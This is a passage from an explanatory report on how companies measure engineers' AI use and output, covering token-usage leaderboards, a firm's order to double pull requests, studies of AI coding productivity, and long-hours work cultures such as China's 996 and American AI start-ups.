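| Carla | Gives a vague instruction, so the agent takes 40 steps of 50,000 tokens | 2,000,000 | $10 | 2 |
| Ben | Names the faulty file, so the agent needs 5 steps of 20,000 tokens | 100,000 | $0.50 | 3 |
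| Ana | Spots the faulty line and corrects it by hand | 0 | $0 | 4 |

Each of them fixed one bug, but Dan ranks first because he spent 50 times as much as Ben. Ana ranks last because she knew the code well enough not to need the tool. If a manager treats the ranking as a measure of skill, Ben has an incentive to describe his bug less clearly next week, since that would increase his AI use.

Reversing the ranking wouldn't help, because Ana would then come first even if she had taken all day, and so would a colleague who did nothing.

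The number of tokens an engineer uses, *T*, equals the useful work done, *V*, multiplied by the tokens used per unit of that work, *c*. An engineer can climb a ranking of *T* by raising either one, but *c* is much easier to raise, since one careless prompt will do it, while raising *V* takes skill and time. Before anyone publishes a ranking, *c* depends mostly on the kind of work people do, so a high *T* may well be a sign that someone is doing a lot with AI. Once people care about their place, those who care most raise *c*, and *T* becomes a less reliable measure of *V*.

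*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to Amazon's ranking of staff by AI use. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Managers once judged programmers by the number of lines of code they wrote, which anyone can raise by padding the code, and Gergely thinks the industry is repeating that mistake with tokens.

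Figures from Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams' work, give a rough idea of how much *c* varies. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the developers who use AI most produce twice as much as others but use ten times the resources. By those figures, they use five times as many tokens per unit of output.

That could still be good value. If an ordinary developer uses $200 of tokens a month and a heavy user $2,000, the extra $1,800 comes with a second developer's worth of output, which would cost far more in salary. But the comparison doesn't show that the tokens caused the difference, since productive developers may have more work to use the tools on.

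A token count also leaves out the extra work that AI use can create for other people. In September 2026 Lütke complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Generating this material raises the sender's token count, but the time colleagues spend reviewing it may not change theirs.

### The case for rankings

Defenders of rankings argue that habits are hard to change. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, worried about Amazon's ranking but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. A list of heavy users takes little effort to make and shows people which colleagues to learn from. Some Amazon employees enjoyed the competition, and many comments on the closure announcement were requests to bring Kirorank back.

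Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended the spending. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. If that is right, the engineer costs twice as much and produces at least five times as much, so each unit of work costs at most 40% of what it did before. The spending would pay for itself as long as his output more than doubled. But Bosworth was describing his best engineer, and a company-wide ranking encourages everyone else to match that engineer's spending, which is much easier than matching his skill.

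Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. He didn't explain the figure. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens.

Shopify is the best example of a ranking that seems to have worked. Gergely believes its 2025 ranking got developers to try tools that were then less capable. Thawar, the head of engineering, asked the highest spenders what they were building, so anyone wasting tokens risked an embarrassing conversation. The company later renamed the list a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending, which caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar found each person's cost per token more useful than their total spending, because expensive tokens tended to come from people doing in-depth work.

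The comparison suggests that a ranking can be a reasonable way to find people worth talking to, if somebody then talks to them. It is only one company, though, and most of the evidence for its success comes from the executive who ran it. Amazon's claim that Kirorank achieved its purpose is harder to accept, since some of the usage came from agents doing nothing useful.

### What companies measure now

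Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments", which count engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This comes closer to measuring output, since a discarded prototype shouldn't count. But it still leaves out Ana, who fixed her bug without AI.

Amazon has an older measure that doesn't depend on the tool developers use. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* describes modelling the cost of software by the developer time spent per deployment, or release of a change to a live system. The researchers used five years of data on thousands of small teams. If AI saves time, the hours per deployment should fall, regardless of who uses it or how much. People could also game this measure by splitting one change into five small deployments. It describes teams over long periods, so it is of little use to a manager who has to rate one engineer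 this year.

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers alongside a new description of their role. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called measures such as token usage "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. He wrote that tokenmaxxing was at odds with frugality, a stated company principle. He added that when an engineer's work does not benefit from AI, this is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons and take them to a manager.

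He kept the measures, however, arguing that outcomes take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, and that usage had so far correlated well with results. He told managers to look at the tenth of staff who use AI least, to understand why, and at the tenth who use it most, to check that their output had risen to match. He also thought it appropriate for engineers to use the figures, with care, when thinking about their careers.

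This is a better use of the numbers than Kirorank, because heavy use now leads to questions rather than a badge. Terkowitz's correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since the teams that adopted AI most eagerly may already have been the most productive. Engineers near the bottom of the list can also still expect to have to explain their position. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that the memo leaves open whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions. The engineers who had doubted Amazon's earlier assurance did not get a firmer one. The memo also did not create the working groups that the open letter had demanded, but it gave each engineer a way to object individually through their manager.

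Elsewhere the concern has moved from too little use to too much spending. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports that the consulting firm set this monthly limit in October, although some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. A low limit on everyone has the same flaw as a ranking, because it is based on the number of tokens used and not on what they produced. Uber's technology chief said in August that the tokenmaxxing phase was ending, according to *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company had reduced its AI costs while its staff used AI more.

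Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, proposes ranking engineers by how much they produce instead. That would put Ana level with Dan. It would also make output the target, and engineers can inflate that too, by submitting more and smaller changes or by leaving the checking to someone else.

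## A firm that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests each of them produced. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on what engineers could spend on the tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and five colleagues studied the company's records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

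The company reached the target in the tenth month, but how it did so matters more to the argument about such orders.

### Separating the order from the tools

Everyone received the order at once, but usage logs show that developers started using the AI tools Cursor and Claude Code at different times, some before June 2025. If the order alone made people submit more pull requests, everyone's count should have jumped that summer, whereas if the tools did it, each developer's count should have risen in the month they first used them.

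The researchers therefore measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among colleagues in the same months. A holiday or a company-wide rush to meet the target affects both groups, so its effect cancels out. The main analysis used the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them used AI and 113 never did.

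This comparison works only if the output of people who started using AI would otherwise have changed in step with their colleagues', which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The records support it, because developers' output was not pulling ahead of their colleagues' in the months before they started. But a developer who took up AI in October may also have decided that month to work harder, and the records can't rule that out. The logs also missed some AI use, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI's work. This probably makes the tools look a little less useful than they were.

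### What doubled, and how much of it came from AI

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Changes in staff don't explain the rise, since the average for the 246 developers active in both periods rose from 22.9 to 49.3.

Developers' output barely changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, then grew as the developer used it more. In the researchers' main estimate, continued use had raised output by a further 31% by April 2026, bringing it to about 1.46 times its level before AI.

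The remaining factor of 1.43, which takes the increase from 1.46 to 2.09, came mostly in early 2026 and raised output among both people who used AI and people who didn't. It could reflect better models that became available to everyone at once, the company's new AI review software, or the pressure of the target itself. The researchers conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09 and that they can't narrow the range with their data.

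Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with colleagues who hadn't yet started, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate the effect because few non-users were left to compare with by 2026. All the methods estimate a gain, but their estimates of its size vary considerably.

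The order may also have had a larger effect than the estimates suggest. If it persuaded people to try the tools, their gains appear in the estimates as an effect of the tools. Finding out how many would have started anyway would require a comparison with a similar company that gave no such order.

The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output over nine months, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and the lightest users gained nothing. Heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause. Junior and senior engineers had similar gains, but managers gained 86%, probably because many had written little code before. Output rose by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

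The company's spending on Claude Code grew much faster than its output, rising from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is still small next to a salary. If an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month, salary and Claude Code together would come to about $358 per pull request in April 2026, compared with $708 in salary alone before the order.

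### Gaming, hours and effort

Developers did not double their output by splitting changes into smaller pull requests or submitting trivial updates. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Based on pull request titles, each developer submitted 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes at April 2026 levels of AI use, while routine maintenance grew about as fast as the total.

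These checks are good evidence against cheating, but weak evidence that the extra output was valuable. AI tools often write wordier code than people do, so a longer change may accomplish no more than a short one. A third of the titles fitted no category. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a fix than with a new feature. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, where they could have looked for fixed bugs and shipped features.

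Working hours grew modestly. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity far from their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. They averaged 0.6 active weekend days a month, up from 0.3. The researchers calculate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the total gain. Even that is probably an overestimate, because every additional pull request leaves a time stamp whether or not the person worked longer.

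After developers took up AI, the time between their first and last recorded actions of the day also grew by about 40 minutes. Over 15 active days a month, that adds up to ten hours, if they worked through the extra time. The records don't show whether they did, because they would look the same for someone who stayed at the desk and someone who went for a run and then approved an agent's work.

Effort is even harder to measure. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, so work may well have intensified. But agents wrote most of the code by then, and a change written by an agent may take the engineer less effort than one typed by hand. The logs can't show how hard people were working or how tired they were at the end of the day.

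### What happened to the colleagues who checked the code

When a change causes trouble, engineers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI.

Reverts are a crude measure of quality, though, because engineers revert changes that break something but rarely revert working code that nobody will understand in two years. The researchers also had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain.

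By the end of the period, AI-labelled changes made up about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because there were more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The company handled the extra reviewing partly by having people review more, but mostly with automated AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

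The table scales the company's figures to every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing in total, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of reviews with comments per person hardly changed. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comments, which roughly doubled per reviewer. The number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold.

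The company's developers relied on agents to write far more of their code, and they gave each change less attention. This helps explain how the company doubled its output without the 64-hour week that the same order would impose on the hypothetical engineer, who checks every change as carefully as before.

Careful review did not get faster. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar changes by the same author in the same month. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved only because more changes skipped careful review.

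The bypass has a reasonable defence. Even before the order, reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment, and some may barely have glanced at the code. An automated reviewer reads every line it receives without getting bored. If it catches the faults that people used to catch, the company has spared its engineers a tedious job.

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the engineer Osmani (2026) argues that teams use review to build shared context and ownership as well as to find faults. If only one person and an agent have ever read a piece of code, the team has a problem when that person leaves. He also argues that a pull request without evidence that it works just moves work "downstream". The company's target rewarded the author of such a request as much as the author of a well-tested one, and gave no credit to the colleague who spent an hour finding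 the flaw.

### Where the gain goes between code and product

A merged pull request still has to go through further steps before customers can use the code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and two newer kinds of agent, one that works alongside the developer and one that completes tasks alone.

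They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A developer from the same week would have been a poor comparison because someone who appears not to use AI may be using it privately. They then tracked each adopter's output for about 30 weeks.

Developers made 40% more commits (saved bundles of related changes) with autocomplete, 140% more when they also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% more when they added a third kind of tool. The gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product.

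| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software. Some of the gap is padding, since agents write wordy code. The rest comes from work that agents do less well or not at all. An agent can write three versions of a search feature in a morning, but someone has to choose one, combine it with colleagues' changes, test it on an old phone and decide whether it is ready for customers. If those steps still take a person a week, faster coding mostly adds to the work waiting for that person.

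Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula. Let *G* be the factor by which output has grown at one stage. If people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output there grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 0.75 is the weight of the material that arrives from the previous stage, and the 0.25 that of the human work added to it. The power of −3 follows from their estimate that the two are poor substitutes, just as extra bicycle frames are of little use without wheels.

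Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54 times as many files, and applying it again gives 1.30 times as many commits. After five steps it predicts 1.09 times as many releases, and the measured figure was 1.10. By the same arithmetic, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, exceeding that limit because they also help with stages after the writing. The economists chose two numbers to fit five measurements, so the formula describes the pattern well, but the close match does not prove what causes it.

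By a rough estimate from the formula, a company that resembled these GitHub developers would get about 25% more releases if it doubled its pull requests. The formula assumes that nobody changes tasks, so the company could do better by moving people from writing code to testing and releasing it.

Demirer gives similar advice, which Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Demirer recommends making teams smaller first, since small teams have fewer communication problems, and then putting resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. Managers could retrain people for those jobs, hire for them, or keep all their developers and run more teams. These options affect engineers very differently, since a smaller team can mean a new project or a redundancy notice.

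More software has reached the public, but people don't seem to be using more of it. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Releases of Chrome extensions also roughly doubled, and releases in Google's Android store recovered a little. Yet in all three stores, the total downloads or ratings that each month's new releases collected in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from about 79% to 86%.

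The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than they had before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also had barely a year of data from after agents became common, and a good app can take longer than three months to attract users.

These results apply less well to an engineer at a large company. The data cover public code and leave out software that businesses build for their own use or sell to one another, where a customer may have asked for the feature before anyone wrote it. Some of the measured gain may also arise because people try new tools during busy spells. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, showed a lasting 23% rise in commits. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of two rival agents, possibly because different kinds of developer choose different tools.

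### Experiments that timed developers at work

The most quoted evidence against productivity targets is now out of date. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, but tasks took 19% longer with it (the plausible range was 2% to 39%).

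METR (2025) thought the safer lesson was "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI", and suspected that AI might not slow developers down in general. The developers in its study had overestimated the effect by about 40 percentage points. Larger experiments found a speedup. Three companies gave a random selection of their developers an autocomplete tool, and *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports a combined gain of 26% in completed tasks among 4,867 developers, with less experienced people gaining most. METR's developers knew their large, mature projects very well. The company that ordered a doubling also saw little gain in its older code.

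METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For 47 new recruits the gain was 4%, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include zero, but METR believes both estimates are probably too low because the trial had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

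METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it could not tell from the trial by how much.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates put the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time it once took, but who may never have needed one.

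The respondents were not a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Is an order to double output reasonable?

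The evidence supports expecting real gains from AI, but not expecting every engineer to double output because management orders it. The company that doubled its output had unlimited tool budgets and plenty of new code, and it still needed ten months. The researchers call their estimate an upper bound for the industry. A team that maintains a ten-year-old billing system might get a small fraction of that gain, and its members would look like poor performers under the same target.

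The studies disagree about whether such an order has to come early. At the company with the target, gains grew with use, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model came out. That suggests practice matters and an early push helps. Among the GitHub developers, the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues credit the model more than the practice, much as Parakhin did at Shopify. If they are right, a company that waits loses less than its executives fear. Data from the company with the target can't settle the question, because the comparison misses any gain that a better model gives everyone in the same month, and only 36 developers had any month without AI after the last release.

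He and his colleagues recommend that employers plan over several quarters and build up use of the tools before demanding the result. They also recommend setting targets for how much human review changes get, and deciding in advance which changes can go without it. Under these conditions, measured output would rise more slowly, and the company would also measure reviewing, which it didn't do under this order.

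A manager can read the company's figures as a success. Output per engineer doubled within a year, with gains for both junior and senior staff. Engineers worked about one more day a month, and the share of changes that had to be undone did not rise. The cost of each pull request probably fell by half, even including the cost of the tools. People who barely used AI gained nothing, which this manager sees as a reason to insist that they use it. Releases may grow more slowly than code, but few earlier tools could match a 30% increase in releases from the same staff.

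An engineer at the same company can point out that the tools and months of practice raised output, while the order itself had little effect. Engineers now produce 2.5 pull requests per active day, up from 1.4, and have twice as many from colleagues to check. About a third of changes go in without anyone reading them, and someone on the team still has to get up at night if one fails. If most of the extra code never becomes a product that people use, it doesn't bring in money for a pay rise either, but the company can still judge next year's work against the new rate of 44 pull requests a month.

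## The 72-hour week in China and in American AI companies

The developers who doubled their output on their employer's orders worked only about one more day a month. Some technology companies ask for far longer hours. The best-known schedule is "996", which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. It spread through China's internet companies in the 2010s. The Chinese authorities declared it illegal in 2021, but some American AI start-ups have copied it since 2025.

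### The programmers' protest

In March 2019 a group of Chinese programmers set up a page called 996.ICU on GitHub. The name came from a joke among developers that anyone who works 996 risks ending up in an intensive care unit (Chappell, 2021). The page named companies that used the schedule, and its supporters wrote a software licence that forbade those companies to use any code released under it. Within two weeks about 200,000 people had bookmarked the page. Several Chinese web browsers blocked it, and employees of Microsoft and GitHub opened a second page in support because they feared censorship.

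Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, defended 996 as a "huge blessing" and argued that nobody succeeds without extra effort and time. Long weeks did raise some employees' pay. In 2021 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, stopped requiring its staff in China to work a sixth day every second week, and some of them lost 17% of their pay, according to The Star's *Not my pay! Some tech workers bemoan China's crackdown on compulsory overtime* (2021). Chinese law would explain a drop of that size, because work on a rest day earns double pay. A fortnight of 11 working days therefore pays as much as 12 ordinary days, and losing the extra day cuts pay by two-twelfths, or about 17%.

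### How far 996 exceeds the legal limit

The *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994) limits work to eight hours a day and an average of 44 hours a week. After consulting the union and the workers, an employer may add overtime, normally an hour a day and never more than three, up to 36 hours a month. That overtime averages about 8 hours a week over the year, which brings the legal maximum to about 52 hours a week.

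Shanghai Municipal Government's *Working hours* (2023) gives China's standard week as now 40 hours, and permitted overtime raises the limit to about 48. A 72-hour 996 schedule exceeds the standard week by 32 hours, or about 139 hours a month, nearly four times the permitted overtime. Even an employee who takes two hours of breaks a day works 60 hours a week.

On 26 August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published ten overtime disputes and warned that 996 seriously violates the law. Caixin's *It's Illegal to Make Employees Work 12 Hours a Day* (2021) describes two of them. In one, a courier company had dismissed an employee who refused to work 996, and arbitrators ordered it to pay him 8,000 yuan ($1,234). In the other, an internet company had counted the hours from 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. as dinner and rest, so overtime began at 9 p.m. On a 996 schedule, this rule would leave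 18 hours a week uncounted. The court rejected the rule and awarded the employee 32,000 yuan. Chappell reports a third case, in which a court held two companies jointly responsible for compensating the family of a worker named Li.

The ten disputes clarified existing law without adding to it. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021), a legal blog post, explains that lower courts must consult such cases in similar disputes but don't have to follow them. According to the post, the cases were unlikely to end overwork.

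They also left it to the employee to bring a claim, and employers can save a lot by not paying overtime until someone does. Suppose a programmer earns 20,000 yuan a month for a 40-hour week and works a full 72 hours. The law requires 150% of normal pay for the 20 extra weekday hours and 200% for the 12 on Saturday, which together equal 54 ordinary hours, so the employer owes another 27,000 yuan a month. An award of 32,000 yuan, the sum in the internet company's case, would cover about five weeks of this overtime.

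### What enforcement has followed

Enforcement has been sporadic, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. Many companies renamed the schedule "big week/small week", with a sixth working day in alternate weeks. Others got permission from local labour bureaus to use flexible hours. Employees on that system generally receive no overtime pay.

Labour bureaus have since become stricter about granting that permission, although the written rules have not changed. *When Flexibility Turns Costly* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm DLA Piper, says that bureaus in many cities now accept only the most senior executives as "senior managers". Some require proof that field staff spend more than half their working time away from the office, or that an employee earns over three times the local average wage. An ordinary programmer would struggle to qualify. Approvals usually last a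 year, so a company can lose its approval at the next renewal.

The central government has also put pressure on employers. *Companies take actions against excessive overtime* (Cheng, 2025) reports that a State Council plan told local authorities to supervise employers who illegally lengthen working hours. In March 2025, officials fined a Beijing law firm that had failed to correct its illegal hours. A Reuters report in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld called the penalty rare and described new limits at large manufacturers. The appliance maker Midea told staff to leave by 6:20 p.m., and the drone maker DJI cleared its offices by 9 p.m.

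One analyst told Reuters that these manufacturers feared losing European orders because the European Union had adopted a ban on goods made with forced labour. He expected software companies to feel less of this pressure. Radio Free Asia's *"996"能举报到欧盟吗？* (2026) explains that the ban takes effect on 14 December 2027 and does not cover services. By August 2026, videos about reporting employers to the EU had drawn more than 200,000 views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. But long hours alone don't count as forced labour, which requires both a threat of punishment and work the person has not freely chosen. Because the ban excludes services, a programmer whose employer sells only an app could not use it even with proof of threats.

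Official figures don't suggest that the 2021 notice shortened the working week. Employees of Chinese enterprises worked an average of 46.2 hours a week in April 2022 and 49.1 in January 2025. The average was 48.2 in June 2026, according to Trading Economics' *China Jobless Rate Rises More than Expected* (2026). That is about the most the law permits. These figures cover every industry, so programmers' hours may have fallen, but the US-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* still found extreme overtime in technology companies in September 2025. It attributed the overtime to aggressive targets, low wages and employees' desire for job security.

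### American start-ups that advertise long weeks

Nolan (2025) reported that some Silicon Valley AI start-ups were asking employees to work 12-hour days, six days a week, a schedule outlawed in China, in pursuit of productivity and global dominance in AI. Two weeks later, Gergely Orosz (2025) wrote in his newsletter, *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at AI start-ups.

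Rilla, a New York start-up that sells AI tools for coaching salespeople, tells people not to apply unless they are excited about "working 70 hrs per week in person". A Rilla executive told Fortune (2025) that applicants must also read a description of the company's culture before accepting a job. He said that most of the people he hires are former founders or college athletes used to 13-hour days, and that the schedule doesn't suit most people.

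Stating the hours up front is more honest than offering a contract that specifies none and having a manager who expects 70. It makes the effort bargain explicit, and applicants who dislike the terms can look elsewhere. But an engineer with small children can't realistically apply, however good they are. If most AI start-ups hired this way, people who wanted to work in the field would have fewer employers to choose from.

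Investors have encouraged the practice. Harry Stebbings, who runs the venture fund 20VC, told European founders that "7 days a week is the required velocity to win right now", as Royle (2026) reports in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*. Some companies are reportedly considering 996 clauses in employment contracts. An investor with money in 30 start-ups can do well if one of them wins, but each employee gives up evenings and weekends for a single company that will probably fail.

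### Ninety-hour sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 the BBC reported on working conditions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, based on accounts from current and former employees. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026), some at OpenAI and Anthropic said that sprints, the intense periods before a release, could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A 90-hour week averages almost 13 hours a day with no days off.

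One former member of OpenAI's technical staff said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. They described crisis meetings, weekend work and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden dismissal. In 2026 OpenAI recommended that other employers trial a four-day week, but it had not tried one while this person worked there. The former employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except during sprints.

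Meta employees said the company had moved people onto AI projects with little warning, a practice staff called being "drafted". A former employee said that anyone who refused had to resign. These employees had even less choice than Rilla's applicants, because they had originally accepted a different job, and the hours came with the reassignment. Meta has reportedly since softened the practice.

The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and were recalling their own hours, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their accounts are good evidence that such weeks happen, but not of how common they are. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment. Earlier reporting is consistent with these accounts. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarises a Wall Street Journal article of October 2025 in which many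 researchers at AI laboratories compared their situation to war.

Employees can also end up working longer without being told to. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, told the BBC that the time AI saves goes into adopting new tools and checking their output, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*.

### Why American law allows it

US federal law sets no maximum working week for anyone aged 16 or over, but it discourages long weeks by requiring overtime pay. The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #17E* (2024) explains that employers must pay most workers one and a half times their usual rate for each hour beyond 40, but that people in certain computer jobs are exempt.

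To qualify for the exemption, an employee must earn a salary of at least $684 a week ($35,568 a year), or $27.63 an hour if paid hourly, according to the federal regulation as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Nearly every American software engineer earns more than the salary minimum. The employee's main duty must also be skilled work such as systems analysis. The US Department of Labor issued a new rule in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down and the department returned to the $684 threshold.

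California sets a much higher pay threshold for exempting computer professionals from overtime. For 2026 it is $122,573.13 a year or $58.85 an hour, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Announces 2026 Increase in Computer Professional Exemption Compensation Rate* (2025). A San Francisco start-up that pays a junior programmer $100,000 and makes up the difference in shares may therefore owe overtime, unless another exemption applies.

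The table compares what an employer owes for a 72-hour week when the salary covers 40 hours. It counts all 72 hours as work and assumes the Chinese employee gets no other day off in place of Saturday.

| Employee | Longest legal week | Pay due, in ordinary hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese programmer on standard hours | About 48 hours | 94 |
| American worker entitled to overtime | No limit | 88 |
| Exempt American engineer | No limit | 40 |

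An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and is exempt from overtime pay makes $96 an hour in a 40-hour week and $53 an hour in a 72-hour week. With overtime paid at time and a half, the longer week would bring in $440,000 a year. Because of the exemption, the employer pays nothing more for the 32 extra hours, which would otherwise cost more than the first 40.

The exemption has a reasonable defence, since engineers are well paid, many can find another job, and few want to fill in a timesheet. But these arguments are about how to pay for skilled work, and a country could accept them and still limit working hours.

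### South Korea's 52-hour limit

South Korea limits the working week to 52 hours, 40 ordinary hours plus up to 12 of overtime. Chipmakers and the conservative People Power Party wanted to exempt research staff in the semiconductor industry, and some supporters wanted the same for AI. They cited the American exemption for well-paid professionals as a model. Their best argument was that chip development comes in bursts. An engineer who finds a fault shortly before production starts, they said, needs to keep working past the weekly limit, as competitors in Taiwan and the United States can.

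Unions replied that employers could already average hours over longer periods and apply for special extensions. They feared that an exemption for one industry would spread to others. In March 2025 the labour ministry made the extensions easier to use, letting chip researchers work up to 64 hours a week for up to six months at a time. In January 2026 the National Assembly passed a law to support the chip industry but left out the exemption.

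Korean chip researchers can therefore work very long weeks during a difficult project, but only if their employer gets temporary approval from the labour ministry. An American company can start a sprint without government approval and continue it indefinitely.

### Why some engineers accept it

Money is one reason for the 72-hour week. American start-ups pay partly in shares, and IBTimes UK's *Forget 9-to-5* reports that they reward long hours with stock options and promotion. Suppose an engineer owns 0.5% of a start-up that has a one in ten chance of selling for $1 billion. The stake would be worth $5 million if the company sold, or $500,000 on average. Working 72 hours a week instead of 40 adds 6,400 hours over four years of 50 working weeks. If the company would have no chance without those hours, the engineer earns an average of about $78 for each one. A founder with 20% would earn an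 average of $3,125 per extra hour, which helps explain why founders find the schedule easier to justify.

That sum overstates the financial case for working long weeks, because one engineer's extra hours rarely decide whether a company succeeds. Extra hours matter more in a team of five than in a company of thousands, so the financial case is strongest at the smallest start-ups. At the large laboratories, some researchers have already become multimillionaires, though several told the Journal that they had no time to enjoy the money.

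Engineers also accept long weeks because they believe the race will be short. According to Moneywise, Caroline Winnett, who runs a start-up programme at the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies building AI now would capture the market and that the opportunity might last only a few years. Many researchers also find the work fascinating. Josh Batson of Anthropic described it as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

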